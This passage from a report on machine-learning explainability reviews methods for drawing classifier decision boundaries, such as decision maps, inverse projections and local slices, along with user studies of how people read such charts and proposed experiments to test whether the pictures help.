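They applied this to 5,000 points from each of five datasets, before and after projecting the points to the map and back. The original MNIST images of handwritten digits scored 53.3. The reconstructed images scored 3.9 with DBM, 2.0 with SDBM and 6.0 with DeepView. An inverse projection that recovered the images exactly would have kept the score at 53.3.

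The estimate for the original digits is too high, since earlier studies had put the intrinsic dimension of MNIST between 13 and 33. One reason is that the 95% rule counts directions that hardly matter. Suppose two directions hold 85% of the variance and another hundred hold 0.15% each. The rule needs 67 of the small ones to get past 95%, so it gives 69, although the points lie close to a plane. Wang and Telea ran into this problem when they added iLAMP to the comparison in 2025, and changed the rule to count only directions that hold at least 1% of the variance, which gives 2 in this example.

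The large neighbourhoods probably inflate the estimate too. With 5,000 images there are about 500 of each digit, so 120 neighbours can be nearly a quarter of the 3s. The data are curved over an area that wide, and a curved sheet spans more straight directions than it has dimensions. Wang and Telea chose 120 so that the same setting would work for their synthetic data, which varied in up to 100 directions.

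| | Digits, 95% rule | Digits, 1% rule | Phone recordings, 95% rule | Phone recordings, 1% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 53.3 | 20.0 | 54.0 | 24.6 |
| After DBM round trip | 3.9 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| After SDBM round trip | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| After DeepView round trip | 6.0 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 8.3 |

The 1% rule gives an estimate for the digits within the published range, but it underestimates the dimension of synthetic data generated to vary equally in 100 directions. Each direction holds 1% of the variance on average, and chance pushes many of them below the threshold. The 1% rule returned 39.6 for these data, and the 95% rule returned 66.1.

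The choice of rule changes the size of the gap but not the conclusion. For DBM on the digits, the data have about 14 times the dimension of the round trip under one rule and about four times under the other. Suppose the data vary equally in d directions and we step a distance of 1 from a point on the map's surface to a nearby data point. If the surface is flat there, the data point is typically √((d − 2)/d) from the surface, which is 0.92 for d = 13 and 0.98 for d = 53. On either estimate, nearly all the variation around the surface is in directions that the map leaves out.

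The round-trip scores above 2 don't contradict the geometric argument, because they come from 5,000 scattered points, and a surface that bends between those points spreads them over more than two directions. For a finer view, Wang and Telea also applied the procedure to the inputs behind a full map of 500 by 500 pixels. In the 2024 measurements, DBM and SDBM scored exactly 2 almost everywhere. DeepView averaged 2.2, with values up to 9 near the data points of the phone recordings. When the researchers recomputed some of those areas at a much higher resolution, the values fell close to 2.

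Any smooth surface looks flat at a high enough resolution, so the close-up measurement would eventually come out near 2. The coarse measurement is more informative because it shows how much a surface bends at the scale of the pixels people look at. By that measure, the DBM and SDBM surfaces barely bend, and the DeepView surface bends only near the data.

Reducing the data to two dimensions is only one cause of the loss. In 2025 Wang and Telea let DBM and SDBM use up to 25 coordinates instead of two. The result can't be drawn as a map, but it tests the inverse projection. Reconstruction errors fell, most of all for DBM, and the dimension of the reconstructed data rose and then levelled off. Even with many more than two coordinates, the inverse projection did not always recover the full dimension of the original data.

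### Smooth surfaces and rough ones

DBM and SDBM produce smooth surfaces that pass near the data points but miss many of them. DeepView's surface is rougher and runs closer to the points. In the 2025 comparison, the round-trip mean squared error on the digits was 0.029 for DeepView, 0.037 for DBM and 0.053 for SDBM. The methods ranked in the same order on the phone recordings.

iLAMP and the radial basis function method pass exactly through every data point, so their error there is zero. iLAMP achieves this with a heap of disconnected triangles that covered more of the three-feature Iris space than any other method but was not smooth at all. Radial basis functions gave a smoother surface that changes quickly only close to the data points, which puts that method between the two extremes.

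A sixth method, iMDS, shows that a high dimension does not guarantee quality. It inverts MDS using randomly chosen data points. Its round trip for the digits had a dimension of 28.7 under the 1% rule, compared with 20.0 for the digits themselves, but the returned images were noise. The extra dimensions came from the random choices, which had scattered the inputs around what was otherwise nearly a plane.

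Wang and Telea recommend the smooth methods because smooth maps are easier to interpret and because a crumpled surface can turn a slight change in the classifier into a large change in the map. They consider imperfect agreement with the data points a minor drawback. However, they judged the maps' suitability by eye, expecting zones and boundaries to look smooth, and used only two real datasets.

The choice also depends on the reader's question. A surface some distance from the data shows how the classifier extrapolates, while a surface through the data shows how it treats inputs similar to the data. Smooth methods have their own weakness. In DBM and SDBM maps, the inputs that the pixels represent change fastest along the boundaries, so the exact position of those lines is doubtful.

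If the data lie on a two-dimensional sheet, like photographs of a teapot that can spin and tilt, Wang expects any of these methods to follow it and give similar maps. If the data vary in more directions, the surface can follow only part of them, and which part depends on the method. None of the methods is designed to place its surface near the classifier's actual boundaries, where it would be most useful for studying them.

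### Pulling the surface towards an example

Watkin and colleagues' Shapley maps replace one fixed surface with another, which may agree better or worse with the data. The method in *LCIP* (2026) instead lets the user move the surface. A projection keeps only two numbers about each input, so the method trains a network to recover some of the lost information.

The method uses three networks. An encoder, Enc, reduces an input x to a list z of 16 numbers. A decoder, Dec, rebuilds x from z and the input's position y on the map. The third network tries to predict y from z, and the encoder and decoder train to minimise

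(error in rebuilding x) − λ·(error in predicting y from z)

Subtracting this term trains the encoder to leave out of z whatever the position already contains. Without it, z can hold everything and the decoder can ignore the position. In a test on the digits with t-SNE, a separate network could explain 89% of the variation in position from z without the term and 1% with it. With the term, the position mostly determined which digit appeared, and z determined its style, such as how far it slanted.

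Most pixels have no data point and hence no z of their own, so the software interpolates z from the data points around them. This gives a starting surface much like those of other methods. The user then picks a source position s on the map and a target example t from the data. For every pixel p, the input becomes

Dec(p, zₚ + α · exp(−‖p − s‖² / 2σ²) · (Enc(t) − zₛ))

The last bracket is the target's lost information minus the source's. The slider α sets how much of this difference to add, and σ sets how far the change spreads over the map. With α = 0.9, the source gets 90% of the difference, a pixel at distance σ from it gets 55%, and a pixel at distance 3σ gets 1%. A negative α moves the surface away from the target.

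The researchers measured how much more of the input space this reaches by estimating the inputs' intrinsic dimension, counting directions with at least 5% of the variance. For inputs computed from a 100 by 100 grid of map positions, the estimate was about 2 almost everywhere. It rose to about 3 when they applied the change to the whole map at 50 values of α between 0 and 0.2 and pooled the 500,000 inputs.

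This is expected, since two coordinates and one slider give three independent directions. More targets would add more directions. The decoder takes only 18 numbers, two for the position and 16 for z, so the inputs it can return vary in at most 18 directions. That is fewer than the 20 that Wang and Telea estimated for the digits, but within the published range of 13 to 33.

One demonstration of movable decision maps used six clusters in a three-feature space, with a small neural network as the classifier. At α = 0.9 the surface bulged towards the target, and at α = −0.8 it bulged the other way. The zones on the map changed each time because the surface passed through parts of the classifier that the original map had missed. With three features, one slider is enough to sweep the surface through the region around the source. In a space with 20 independent directions, a surface moved by one slider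 would leave 17 unexplored.

The screen still shows only one surface at a time, so the user has to remember how the zones looked at other settings. It is also hard to tell what the slider changes, because that depends on what the projection lost. In images, the slider often changes a recognisable style, but in a table of blood tests it might shift dozens of values slightly, with no picture to help the user make sense of them.

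The researchers write that the method cannot go beyond mixtures of the examples in the data. All 15 participants in a study could make pictures of other dogs smile by using a laughing dog as the target, but they mostly failed to transfer the expression to a cat. The study tested image editing rather than decision maps. The same limit matters for classifiers, though, because a decoder trained to rebuild real images would probably never produce the slightly altered photographs that Paiton and colleagues found just across a boundary. A user could explore the surface in every available direction and still miss them.

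### A flat map around one input

Sohns, Garth and Leitte (2023), in *Decision Boundary Visualization for Counterfactual Reasoning*, give up on covering the data and draw the boundary around one chosen input. Their tool is for people who want to know what would have to change for the classifier to give a different label. It works as follows:

1. Rescale the features to the same spread and find 100 of the chosen input's nearest neighbours, half with its predicted label and half with others.
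2. Find the two perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ along which these neighbours vary most.
3. Turn each position (x, y) on the map into the input i + x·d₁ + y·d₂, where i is the chosen input.
4. Colour each pixel by the classifier's label for its input, and plot the neighbours on top.

The result is a flat slice, tilted at an angle that depends on the local data. The neighbours with other labels turn it towards a nearby boundary. Distances on the slice are true distances in the rescaled features, so Sohns and colleagues prefer it to a curved map for judging how far away a boundary is. A map of 300 by 300 pixels took under 0.3 seconds to produce, so users can zoom in, click on a position to see its feature values, or move to another input.

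Users can also hold constant any features that cannot change. For example, the lender's applicant A has repaid no loans and has z = −2. With all three features free to vary, the nearest boundary point is 2/√14 = 0.53 away in the original units, but reaching it requires 0.43 of a repaid loan. If the number of repaid loans stays fixed, the distance rises to 2/√5 = 0.89, and the applicant could reach the boundary with 0.4 more years and 0.8 more in income.

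Their main example is a neural network that predicts a space shuttle radiator's position from nine sensor readings, with seven possible labels and 99% accuracy. On a plane through one record, they found a boundary that the record could cross if several readings changed together, which charts that varied one sensor at a time did not show. The plane represented records with three of the labels well, since their dots matched the colour behind them. Dots for the other labels often did not match, because those records lay off the plane, where the classifier gives a different label from the one it gives at the point where the dot is drawn.

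The tool has a separate t-SNE or UMAP scatterplot for overview. In early versions, Sohns and colleagues filled in its background with an inverse projection, as a decision map does. They removed it because, in their experiments, it showed nothing about class separation that the dots didn't already show. This was the designers' judgement, not a test with users, but it is a rare published case of people trying a decision map and dropping it.

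Sohns (2026), in *Interactive Exploration of Model Predictions for Multivariate Data*, reports that the local maps preserve distances better and show closer boundaries than earlier approaches. As on any slice, the closest boundary shown may not be the closest overall, because the plane follows the variation in the data and the shortest route to another label may lead out of it. Sohns and colleagues consider this acceptable for counterfactual questions, where a useful answer is a close boundary that one could realistically reach, but it is a serious omission for someone checking whether tiny changes can fool the classifier.

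Sohns and colleagues limit the tool to tables with fewer than about 30 features. Wang and Telea also object that PCA separates clusters poorly, but this matters less here because the plane does not have to display the clusters. Their other objection, that the tool covers only one neighbourhood at a time, matters more because the shuttle data have 58,000 records and an analyst might look at the planes of only a few dozen.

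In principle, many local views can cover a space. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGandr*, do this for image generators, which turn a list of several hundred numbers into a picture. They argue that a single two-dimensional inverse projection cannot recover the information that complex data lose in projection, and they divide the space into neighbourhoods, each with its own principal directions. With more directions per neighbourhood, fewer neighbourhoods are needed to cover the space, but the user has more sliders to operate in each. An analyst who views 20 directions two at a time has 190 planes to look at in each neighbourhood.

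## What studies with people have shown so far

Most experiments relevant to pictures of classifiers tested how well people read charts, for example by judging the value a colour stands for or the number of clusters in a scatterplot. Fewer tested whether people could use a chart to predict or describe what a classifier does. Someone can read a chart accurately and still not understand the classifier, since the chart can leave out most of what the classifier does.

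### Reading colours and contour bands

A filled contour chart groups scores into bands, while smooth shading shows every value. Padilla, Quinan and colleagues tested which is easier to read in *Evaluating the Impact of Binning 2D Scalar Fields*. They recruited 499 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person twelve tasks on the same grey map of hilly ground. About 100 people saw the map with smooth shading. The other four groups saw it divided into bands of 10, 20, 30 or 40 metres, one size per group. Heights on the map spanned 435 metres.

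| Task | Smooth shading | 40-metre bands |
|---|---|---|
| Click on the highest point (average error, as a share of the height range) | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| Give the lowest height next to a chosen point (average error) | 135 m | 86 m |
| Pick the box with the higher average height (correct answers) | 86% | 63% |
| Click on the highest point inside a box (average time) | 12 s | 17 s |

Smooth shading was often faster, but there was no task in which it was clearly more accurate than all the banded versions. On averages, only the coarsest bands did badly, and the 30-metre bands matched smooth shading with 87% correct.

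A chart of classifier scores also shows one number at each position, so these results probably carry over to looking up scores. When Padilla and colleagues asked people to click on any point at 275 metres, the clicks missed by 19% of the height range with 40-metre bands and by 24% with 30-metre bands. Errors of that size on a chart of probabilities would put a reader looking for the 0.5 boundary near 0.3 or 0.7. Drawing the boundary as a line is therefore safer than leaving readers to find it by colour, though the study did not test lines.

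People were also poor at judging steepness. Asked which of two boxes contained the steepest point, 62% chose the wrong one, and the type of shading made no difference. The researchers suspect that people expect steep ground near peaks. On a classifier chart, steepness shows where a small change in the input changes the score most, which matters to anyone checking how fragile a decision is. Readers of such a chart may not make the same assumption about peaks, because they haven't been told that the chart represents hills.

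In *Evaluating Gradient Perception in Color-Coded Scalar Fields*, Reda and Papka showed 105 people 240 pairs of artificial landscapes and asked which of each pair was steeper on average. To choose correctly 75% of the time, people needed an estimated difference in steepness of 2.9 percentage points with a scale from blue through grey to red, and 3.1 with a rainbow scale. They needed 3.6 with viridis, a smooth scale from blue through green to yellow that design guidelines favour. The advantage over viridis was small to moderate. Reda and Papka think that people use the visible patches of colour as a shortcut, because many small patches suggest steep ground.

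Colourful scales also have a cost. In Reda, in *Rainbow Colormaps*, the task was to find the odd one out among six similar fields. Two of the six were in fact odd: one had a different overall distribution of high and low areas, and the other differed only in some small, faint oval features. Each person could pick only one, so the choice showed which difference they had noticed. The first experiment recruited 70 people. Among the trials where they found either odd field, the share that went to the overall difference depended strongly on the colours:

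- 50% with shades of a single blue
- 60% with viridis
- 78% with a scale from blue to orange
- 87% with a rainbow

A second experiment with 70 more people used three colour scales that had different numbers of hues but nearly the same range of brightness. The pattern held, which rules out brightness as the main cause. On a classifier chart, the overall layout of the zones resembles the broad difference and a small patch of unusual scores resembles the faint ovals, so a rainbow chart may show the layout well but hide the patch.

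In the third experiment, 70 people could switch between the blue scale and the blue-to-orange one. The half who switched often were right about the odd field 64% of the time, against 38% for the rest. Reda presents this as evidence that two colour scales complement each other. But people chose whether to switch, and those who did so often also spent longer on each trial (23 seconds against 16), so some of the gap probably comes from effort.

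In *Science in a Blink*, Mateevitsi, Papka and Reda (2024) showed 150 people pairs of fields for 1.5 seconds, asking half of them which field had the higher average and the other half which varied more. To answer correctly three times out of four, people needed the averages to differ by 7.7% of the full range, but the variation had to differ by 40%. Plain grey was the least effective colour scale for judging variation, and viridis and a blue-to-red scale were also better than grey for judging averages. In their own descriptions, people mostly mentioned the colour at the top of the scale, and brightness far less often. The researchers warn that viewers could overestimate the average of a field with a few prominent peaks and low values elsewhere.

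Decision maps often use colour to show the label and brightness to show the classifier's confidence. If readers estimate a field's average from its most striking colours, a few very bright areas could make a classifier look more confident overall than it is. Nobody has tested this on a decision map, where the colours have a different meaning.

*Contour Line Stylization to Visualize Multivariate Information*, by Zahan, Mondal and Gutwin, tested ways to draw three more variables along the contour lines of a first, for example as parallel stripes of varying thickness or rows of tiny pie charts. In the first of three online studies, 63 people each did 57 tasks, such as finding the line along which two variables rise while the third falls. The researchers varied line width, because wide lines are easier to interpret but cover more of the map. The second study varied the number of contour intervals,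 and the third compared five designs on artificial data and real weather data. The lines on a decision map could similarly show feature values. But the studies tested decorated lines, so they don't show how many plain contour lines a chart of classifier scores should have.

All these charts showed data with only two dimensions, and the participants knew what both meant, so reading the chart correctly was enough to answer the whole question. When a chart shows two of a classifier's ten features, a correct reading answers only part of the question, whatever the colour scale.

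### Judging clusters and following tours

Projected scatterplots have had more direct tests, because researchers can check people's answers against the original data. Jiazhi Xia, Yuchen Zhang and colleagues compared twelve projection methods in four controlled experiments (*Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, 2021). People had to identify clusters, decide which cluster a point belonged to, and compare the distances between clusters and their densities.

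UMAP and t-SNE worked best for identifying clusters and their members. Linear methods, such as PCA, were better than non-linear ones for comparing densities. Both results support Jeon and colleagues' advice on when to use t-SNE and UMAP.

People can therefore pick out clusters accurately when the projection shows them faithfully. The 44 students who answered questions about wine data, described in the opening section, had more trouble reasoning about the positions of the dots. None of these tasks involved a classifier.

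Tours are harder to read because the viewer has to combine many moving projections into one shape. The radial tour simplifies this by rotating one chosen feature into and out of the view. Laa and colleagues trace the idea to manual controls that Cook and Buja described in 1997, and note that a user can judge how important a feature is to a model by increasing and reducing its contribution. For example, if two groups separate when bill depth enters the view and merge when it leaves, bill depth matters to the separation.

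In *A Study on the Benefit of a User-Controlled Radial Tour for Variable Attribution* (2022), Nicholas Spyrison, Dianne Cook and Kim Marriott showed people data with two classes and asked which features separated the classes. The 108 participants, recruited online, each did two trials with PCA charts, two with a grand tour and two with a radial tour, for a total of 648 trials. They answered markedly more accurately with the radial tour than with the other two displays, and also preferred it.

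This is the best evidence that any kind of tour helps people, because the question had a correct answer and everyone used all three displays. But the task suited the radial tour, which is designed to show what one feature contributes. Participants judged how the data separate and did not have to judge the shape of a boundary, so we can learn little about slices from the result.

### Testing whether people can predict a classifier

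A simulatability test measures people's understanding of a classifier by asking them to predict its output. The two common forms are forward simulation, in which the person sees a new input and predicts its label, and counterfactual simulation, in which the person sees an input with the classifier's label and predicts the label after a given change. For example, the lender's applicant with two years in the job, an income of 2 and no repaid loans gets the label "will not repay". A counterfactual question could ask what the label would be if the same applicant had repaid two loans. The correct answer is "will repay".

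A careless test of how well people predict a classifier's output can give high scores to people who understand nothing about the classifier. Suppose a classifier and an experienced loan officer are each right about 90% of loan applicants. If there are two labels and they make their mistakes independently, they agree on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of applicants, although the officer has never seen the classifier. A test therefore needs to include inputs that the classifier gets wrong and to measure how well people predict its output without the explanation.

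Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal took both precautions in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They tested 32 trained undergraduates on text and on tables of data. The students first saw examples with the classifier's predictions and tried to predict its output on new inputs. They then studied the examples again with explanations and repeated the test. They could not see the explanations during the test, and the test inputs were balanced between the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions, so knowing the true answer did not help.

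Hase and Bansal compared five types of explanation, including one that showed a series of small changes that carried an input across the decision boundary. They found clear evidence of a benefit in only two cases. LIME, which approximates the classifier near one input with a simple weighted sum, helped people predict labels for tables of data, and a method based on similar examples helped in the counterfactual test. The explanation that crossed the boundary did not clearly help. Because it was a list of steps rather than a picture, this result is only indirect evidence about charts, but it shows that correct information about a boundary does not automatically let people predict what a classifier will do.

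Dennis Collaris and Jarke van Wijk (2022) also tested charts of single features in *Comparative Evaluation of Contribution-Value Plots for Machine Learning Understanding*. The plots, which they had designed themselves, show a feature's contribution to the prediction against the feature's value. In their user study, participants answered more accurately, more confidently and faster with these plots.

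### Drawing the boundary from a few examples

Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, came closer to this report's subject by asking people to draw a decision boundary. Their method selects training examples to show to a user. Older methods pick the most influential examples, those whose removal would change the model's errors most. These are often near duplicates of one another, so DIVINE also selects for variety.

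Bhatt and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which has a straight boundary, on data with two features. The data formed two large clouds of points, one for each label, plus a group of 50 outlying points that shared a label with one of the clouds. They recruited 20 people and showed half of them sets of five points and the other half sets of ten, coloured by predicted label. Each person then drew a line to separate the labels. The researchers scored each line by its cosine similarity to the true boundary, where 1 means that the two point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

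| How the points were chosen | Average score with 5 points | Average score with 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| DIVINE | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Influence alone | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| At random | 0.48 | 0.33 |

With ten points, everyone who saw the varied examples drew almost exactly the right line. The averages for the other methods are harder to interpret because the scores varied widely. For influence alone with ten points, the reported score was 0.39 ± 0.88. If 0.88 is the standard deviation, it is close to the largest possible for scores between −1 and 1 with that average. Seven lines scoring 1 and three scoring −1 would give similar figures. Probably most people drew a line at nearly the right angle, and a few whose lines counted as pointing the opposite way pulled the average down.

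The experiment shows that a good choice of examples helps people find a straight boundary in data with two features. It doesn't show whether a picture of the boundary helps, because nobody saw one. These data couldn't have been used to test that, since a person shown the true line could have just copied it. The researchers call the result promising and hope to extend the study to more dimensions. With ten features, people couldn't draw the boundary, so they would have to be tested on predicting labels instead.

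### Trust and interactive training

Fumeng Yang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, measured whether people trusted a classifier appropriately, accepting its correct predictions and rejecting its wrong ones. They tested 33 people in person, explained the classifier's predictions with similar examples, and varied how the examples looked and how they were arranged on the screen.

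People who had both the classifier and an explanation made much better decisions than people or the classifier alone. The appearance of the examples and feedback about performance strongly affected trust, and spatial layout had a moderate effect. Some hard-to-understand displays led to inappropriate trust. The layouts arranged examples around a single decision and did not map the classifier, so the study supports only the general point that arrangement matters.

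*Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geissler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that draws a scatterplot of a neural network's internal representation of the data while the network is training. Fourteen people with varying experience of machine learning dragged dots or whole clusters to new positions at four points during training, and the network then adjusted towards the new arrangement. Many pulled each class into a tighter cluster or pushed classes apart, and one moved the airplanes away from the birds.

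Compared with ordinary training, the best runs raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on small photographs and 2.2 points on recordings of physical activity, and even the worst runs were more accurate. But the tool adds a term to the training objective that rewards the compactness and separation of the classes as the user arranged them. Ordinary training had no such term, and the study did not test an automatic rule that tightened every cluster. The gain could therefore come entirely from the extra term, rather than from what people understood from the scatterplot.

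### Decision maps and the pyrite study

No published experiment appears to have compared people who had a decision map with people who did not. Oliveira and colleagues, who developed SDBM, wrote in 2022 that studies were needed to show how users interpret such maps. The 15 people who tested the movable inverse projection edited images rather than studying a classifier. The remaining evidence comes from case studies by researchers. In one, DeepView's designers planted a flaw and then found it. In another, the Shapley-based map led to a small gain in accuracy.

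Wang presents a study of pyrite as a step towards filling the gap. Pyrite is a common iron mineral whose trace elements depend on how the surrounding deposit formed. Wang worked with geologists and collected 3,571 published measurements of eleven trace elements in pyrite from six types of origin. They trained four classifiers to predict the origin and drew an SDBM map of one of them.

The researchers chose a support vector machine because its map agreed best with the data. In cross-validation on the training data, it reached 94.2% accuracy, compared with 98.4% for a random forest and 97.8% for a neural network. On held-out measurements, it was right 91% of the time, and 90% of the points kept their predicted label on the map.

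They then applied the classifier and its map to 110 samples from Zaozigou, a gold deposit in China. Geologists disagree about whether its gold came from magma or from fluids released as mountains formed, which would make it an orogenic deposit. For 41 of the samples, which came from sedimentary rock, the classifier and the map gave very different answers:

| Label | Samples given this label by the classifier | Samples in this zone of the map |
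|---|---|---|
| Orogenic | 18 | 16 |
| Carlin (a type of gold deposit in sedimentary rock) | 23 | 6 |
| Sedimentary, without ore | 0 | 19 |

At most 22 of the 41 samples (54%) can lie in the zone of the label that the classifier gave them, far below the 90% on the held-out data. The researchers noticed that the samples formed two groups on the map, one in the orogenic zone and the other around the borders of the orogenic, Carlin and sedimentary zones. They suggest that the pyrite in the first group had reacted with ore-bearing fluids. This may be correct, and a position near several borders does indicate uncertainty. But the classifier never labelled any of these samples sedimentary, so a reader who took the map as a picture of the classifier would have been wrong about 19 of them.

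The main conclusion, that Zaozigou most resembles an orogenic deposit, matched earlier dating evidence. The classifier alone would have led to the same conclusion, since it labelled 74 of the 110 samples orogenic, while 72 lay in the orogenic zone of the map.

The study's other pictures colour each pixel by the amount of one element in the input it represents. The researchers compared these with the zones and concluded that the classifier associates more than 1,000 parts per million of nickel with nickel-copper deposits from magma. They also proposed lead, which geologists have discussed less, as a possible indicator of origin, though Wang notes that its usefulness still needs proof. That suggestion is better evidence than the researchers' impression that the maps helped, because new samples could confirm or refute it.

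A related approach draws the boundary around one misclassified image. Zeng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop model explanation via verbatim boundary identification in generated neighborhoods*, use a neural network to generate variations of the image, such as a series of digits that changes gradually from a 4 to a 9, and colour each one by the classifier's label. In one series, the label changed along with the shape of the loop and the straightness of the line. Another example suggests that sandals with boot-shaped heels confuse a clothing classifier. They conclude that the method could improve people's understanding, but their evidence is a handful of case studies in which they interpret the pictures themselves.

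### Why ratings and anecdotes are weak evidence

Several of these experiments recorded both people's opinions of a display and their performance with it, and the two often did not match. In the study of grey maps, people rated their confidence after every task. The ratings differed between types of shading in only four of the twelve tasks and followed no consistent pattern, even though accuracy sometimes differed a lot. Padilla and colleagues concluded that confidence was not a sensitive measure. Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict which explanations helped.

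Ratings can also measure something other than what people were asked to rate. Bhatt and colleagues showed 20 people two sets of ten training images and asked how trustworthy the resulting model was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The varied set scored 4.1 and the repetitive one 2.6, and one participant explained that variety made it more trustworthy. But choosing which training images to display doesn't change the model, so people were rating the selection.

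In the study where people rearranged clusters, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I fully understand the visualization of my model". They felt that they understood it if their changes had raised the network's accuracy and felt that they didn't if accuracy had not gone up, though they had all looked at the same kind of scatterplot. The interviews were no more reliable. One participant remarked that the network was "not so much a black box anymore", but also said of the tool, "I'm obviously doing something wrong".

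Preference sometimes matches performance. People both liked the radial tour and used it accurately, for example, but the researchers knew this only because they had measured accuracy. Preference can also be a poor guide to what people will use. In Reda's third experiment, half the participants hardly ever changed the colours, despite an on-screen reminder that they could.

An expert's account of a useful picture has a different weakness, which is that nobody knows what the expert would have concluded without the picture. Wang's team found that the classifier used cobalt and nickel to recognise nickel-copper deposits, and noted that geologists already rely on those two elements. This agreement is reassuring about the classifier, but it taught the geologists no new geology. An expert can also find a sensible explanation for a pattern that the projection created. The 19 samples in the sedimentary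 zone did come from sedimentary rock, so their position looked reasonable to a geologist, but the map didn't show that the classifier had labelled them as something else.

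## What experiments would show that these pictures help

Whether a picture helps depends on what its reader is trying to learn, so an experiment has to specify that first. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explaining models and found only 128 with some form of human study. Existing human studies still supply most of the methods needed to test pictures of decision boundaries.

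### What people could understand

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish the model's decision boundary from the task's true boundary, which separates inputs by their correct labels, and from the model's errors, which are the inputs it labels wrongly.

Suppose the lender's classifier predicts repayment when x₁ + 2x₂ is above 8, but applicants really repay only when it is above 10. An applicant with three years in the job and an income of 3 has a total of 9. An experimenter could ask:

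- What will the classifier predict? This tests knowledge of the model's boundary, and the answer is "will repay".
- Will the applicant repay? This tests knowledge of the true boundary, and the answer is no.
- Is the classifier right about this applicant? This tests knowledge of the model's errors, and the answer is again no.

A chart of the classifier's labels shows only what the classifier predicts. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that an explanation computed from the model alone can help people predict the model's labels. Once people can see the predicted label, though, the explanation cannot improve their judgement of the correct label or of the model's errors unless they already know something about the task. Their example is an alien who sorts news articles without understanding any human language. If the word "basketball" is highlighted, the alien can learn which label the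 model attaches to that word, but not whether the label is right.

A decision map coloured only by the classifier's labels is an explanation of this kind. Adding dots coloured by the true labels could help people find errors, because those labels come from outside the model. Confidence shading is a partial exception. A reader who knows nothing about loans should bet on the classifier whether its confidence is 0.55 or 0.95, but should be less sure at 0.55 if the confidence scores are reliable. Experimenters should therefore ask participants how likely an error is, as well as whether there is one.

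What participants already know about the task also affects their answers. Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to predict from age and education whether someone earned over $50,000, with a simulated model's prediction on the screen. People agreed with the model on 54% of questions when they saw the features' real names, and on 71% when the features were called "feature A" and "feature B". An experiment that tests how well people understand the model's boundary should therefore hide the names or use an unfamiliar subject, while one that tests whether they can find the model's errors needs participants who can recognise a wrong label.

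### Four tasks

In the most direct task, participants study labelled examples with the picture, then predict the classifier's label for new inputs. The picture helps if their answers match the classifier's more often than people's answers do without it. The test should contain equal numbers of each label and, like Hase and Bansal's, equal numbers of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and incorrectly.

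A test with the picture on screen measures how well it works as a tool, while a test without it measures what people learned from it. *Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 work on image classifiers, describes an experiment that tested people without the explanations, partly because an explanation can give away the label. A decision map would give it away completely if the software plotted the new input as a dot, since the participant would only have to name a colour. The participant should instead see the input's features or photograph and work out where it belongs on the map. A contour chart or slice ought to help when there are only a few features, because its axes have recognisable meanings. For image classifiers, a decision map ought to help only if people can view the images that its pixels represent.

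Another task is to say which change would flip the label. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants changed one attribute of a mushroom or a wine to get the other label from a classifier, and described their reasoning aloud. Some reused a change from an earlier question. Others picked the most influential feature and moved it until they thought the label had flipped. An answer should therefore count as a success only if it flips the label with a change not much larger than necessary. For the lender's applicant with two years in the job and an income of 2, an income just above 3 is enough. An income of 50 also flips the label, but choosing it takes little knowledge of the boundary. Dividing the smallest sufficient change by the proposed one gives a score of 1/48, or 0.02, for an income of 50 and 0.5 for an income of 4. A change that does not flip the label scores zero. The questions should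 call for changes to different features, so that participants cannot answer them all with one remembered trick. A slice through the input ought to help most because, unlike a decision map, it preserves distances.

Testing whether participants can find a region where the model fails needs a different score. Participants mark an area or state a rule, such as "income below 3 and over ten years in the job". Experimenters then collect fresh inputs from that region and measure the classifier's error rate on them. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of all inputs and on 40% of those in the region, which holds 5% of inputs. The region's error rate is four times the average, and it contains a fifth of all the errors. Both numbers matter, because a participant could get a very high error rate by circling a single misclassified point. Some of the classifiers in the experiment should have no weak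 region, so that experimenters can count false alarms. A scatterplot or decision map that marks the true labels should help participants find weak regions, but a map of the classifier's labels alone should not, unless participants can spot wrong labels themselves.

The last task is to choose which of two models will be more accurate on the data it meets in use, such as next year's applicants. If one model has a clearly higher test accuracy and the applicants do not change, a table of accuracies is enough. Pictures can help only when the two models score alike on test data but differ elsewhere, as the two penguin classifiers may have done. Success means choosing the better model more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Slices of both models along the same plane, or decision maps of both with the same layout, ought to help. In some pairs the better model should have the more ragged picture,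 so that people cannot score well just by preferring tidy zones.

### What to compare the picture with

One group should see no picture, because an explanation can make people worse at predicting what a model will do. *VISIONLOGIC* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of image classifiers on 465 people, some of whom saw no explanation. When people predicted how a model would label huskies and wolves, the paper's own method raised their accuracy by 25% relative to that group, while an older method lowered it by 11%. For kit foxes and red foxes, none of the methods did better than showing no explanation.

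Comparing people who get a picture only with people who don't is a weak test. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation will make people more satisfied than none. People with a picture may also do better because they look at the problem for longer. The other groups should get something to study for the same length of time.

The easiest alternative to produce is a table of the classifier's accuracy for each label and the labels it most often confuses. This table may be hard to improve on for choosing between models, but it doesn't show which change to an input would change the predicted label.

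A stronger comparison condition shows participants the nearest examples to each input, perhaps five similar training inputs with the classifier's labels. Bhatt and colleagues found that ten well-chosen points were enough for people to draw a straight boundary almost exactly, so a picture of the boundary has to help people more than good examples do to justify the effort of making it and learning to read it. The examples should come from the data used to make the picture, so that neither group has more information about the inputs.

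The final group should get a plausible but wrong map, such as one of another model, in the same style and colours. If people do as well with the wrong map as with the right one, they are not using what the map shows. If they do worse than people without a map, they are relying on it without noticing that it is wrong.

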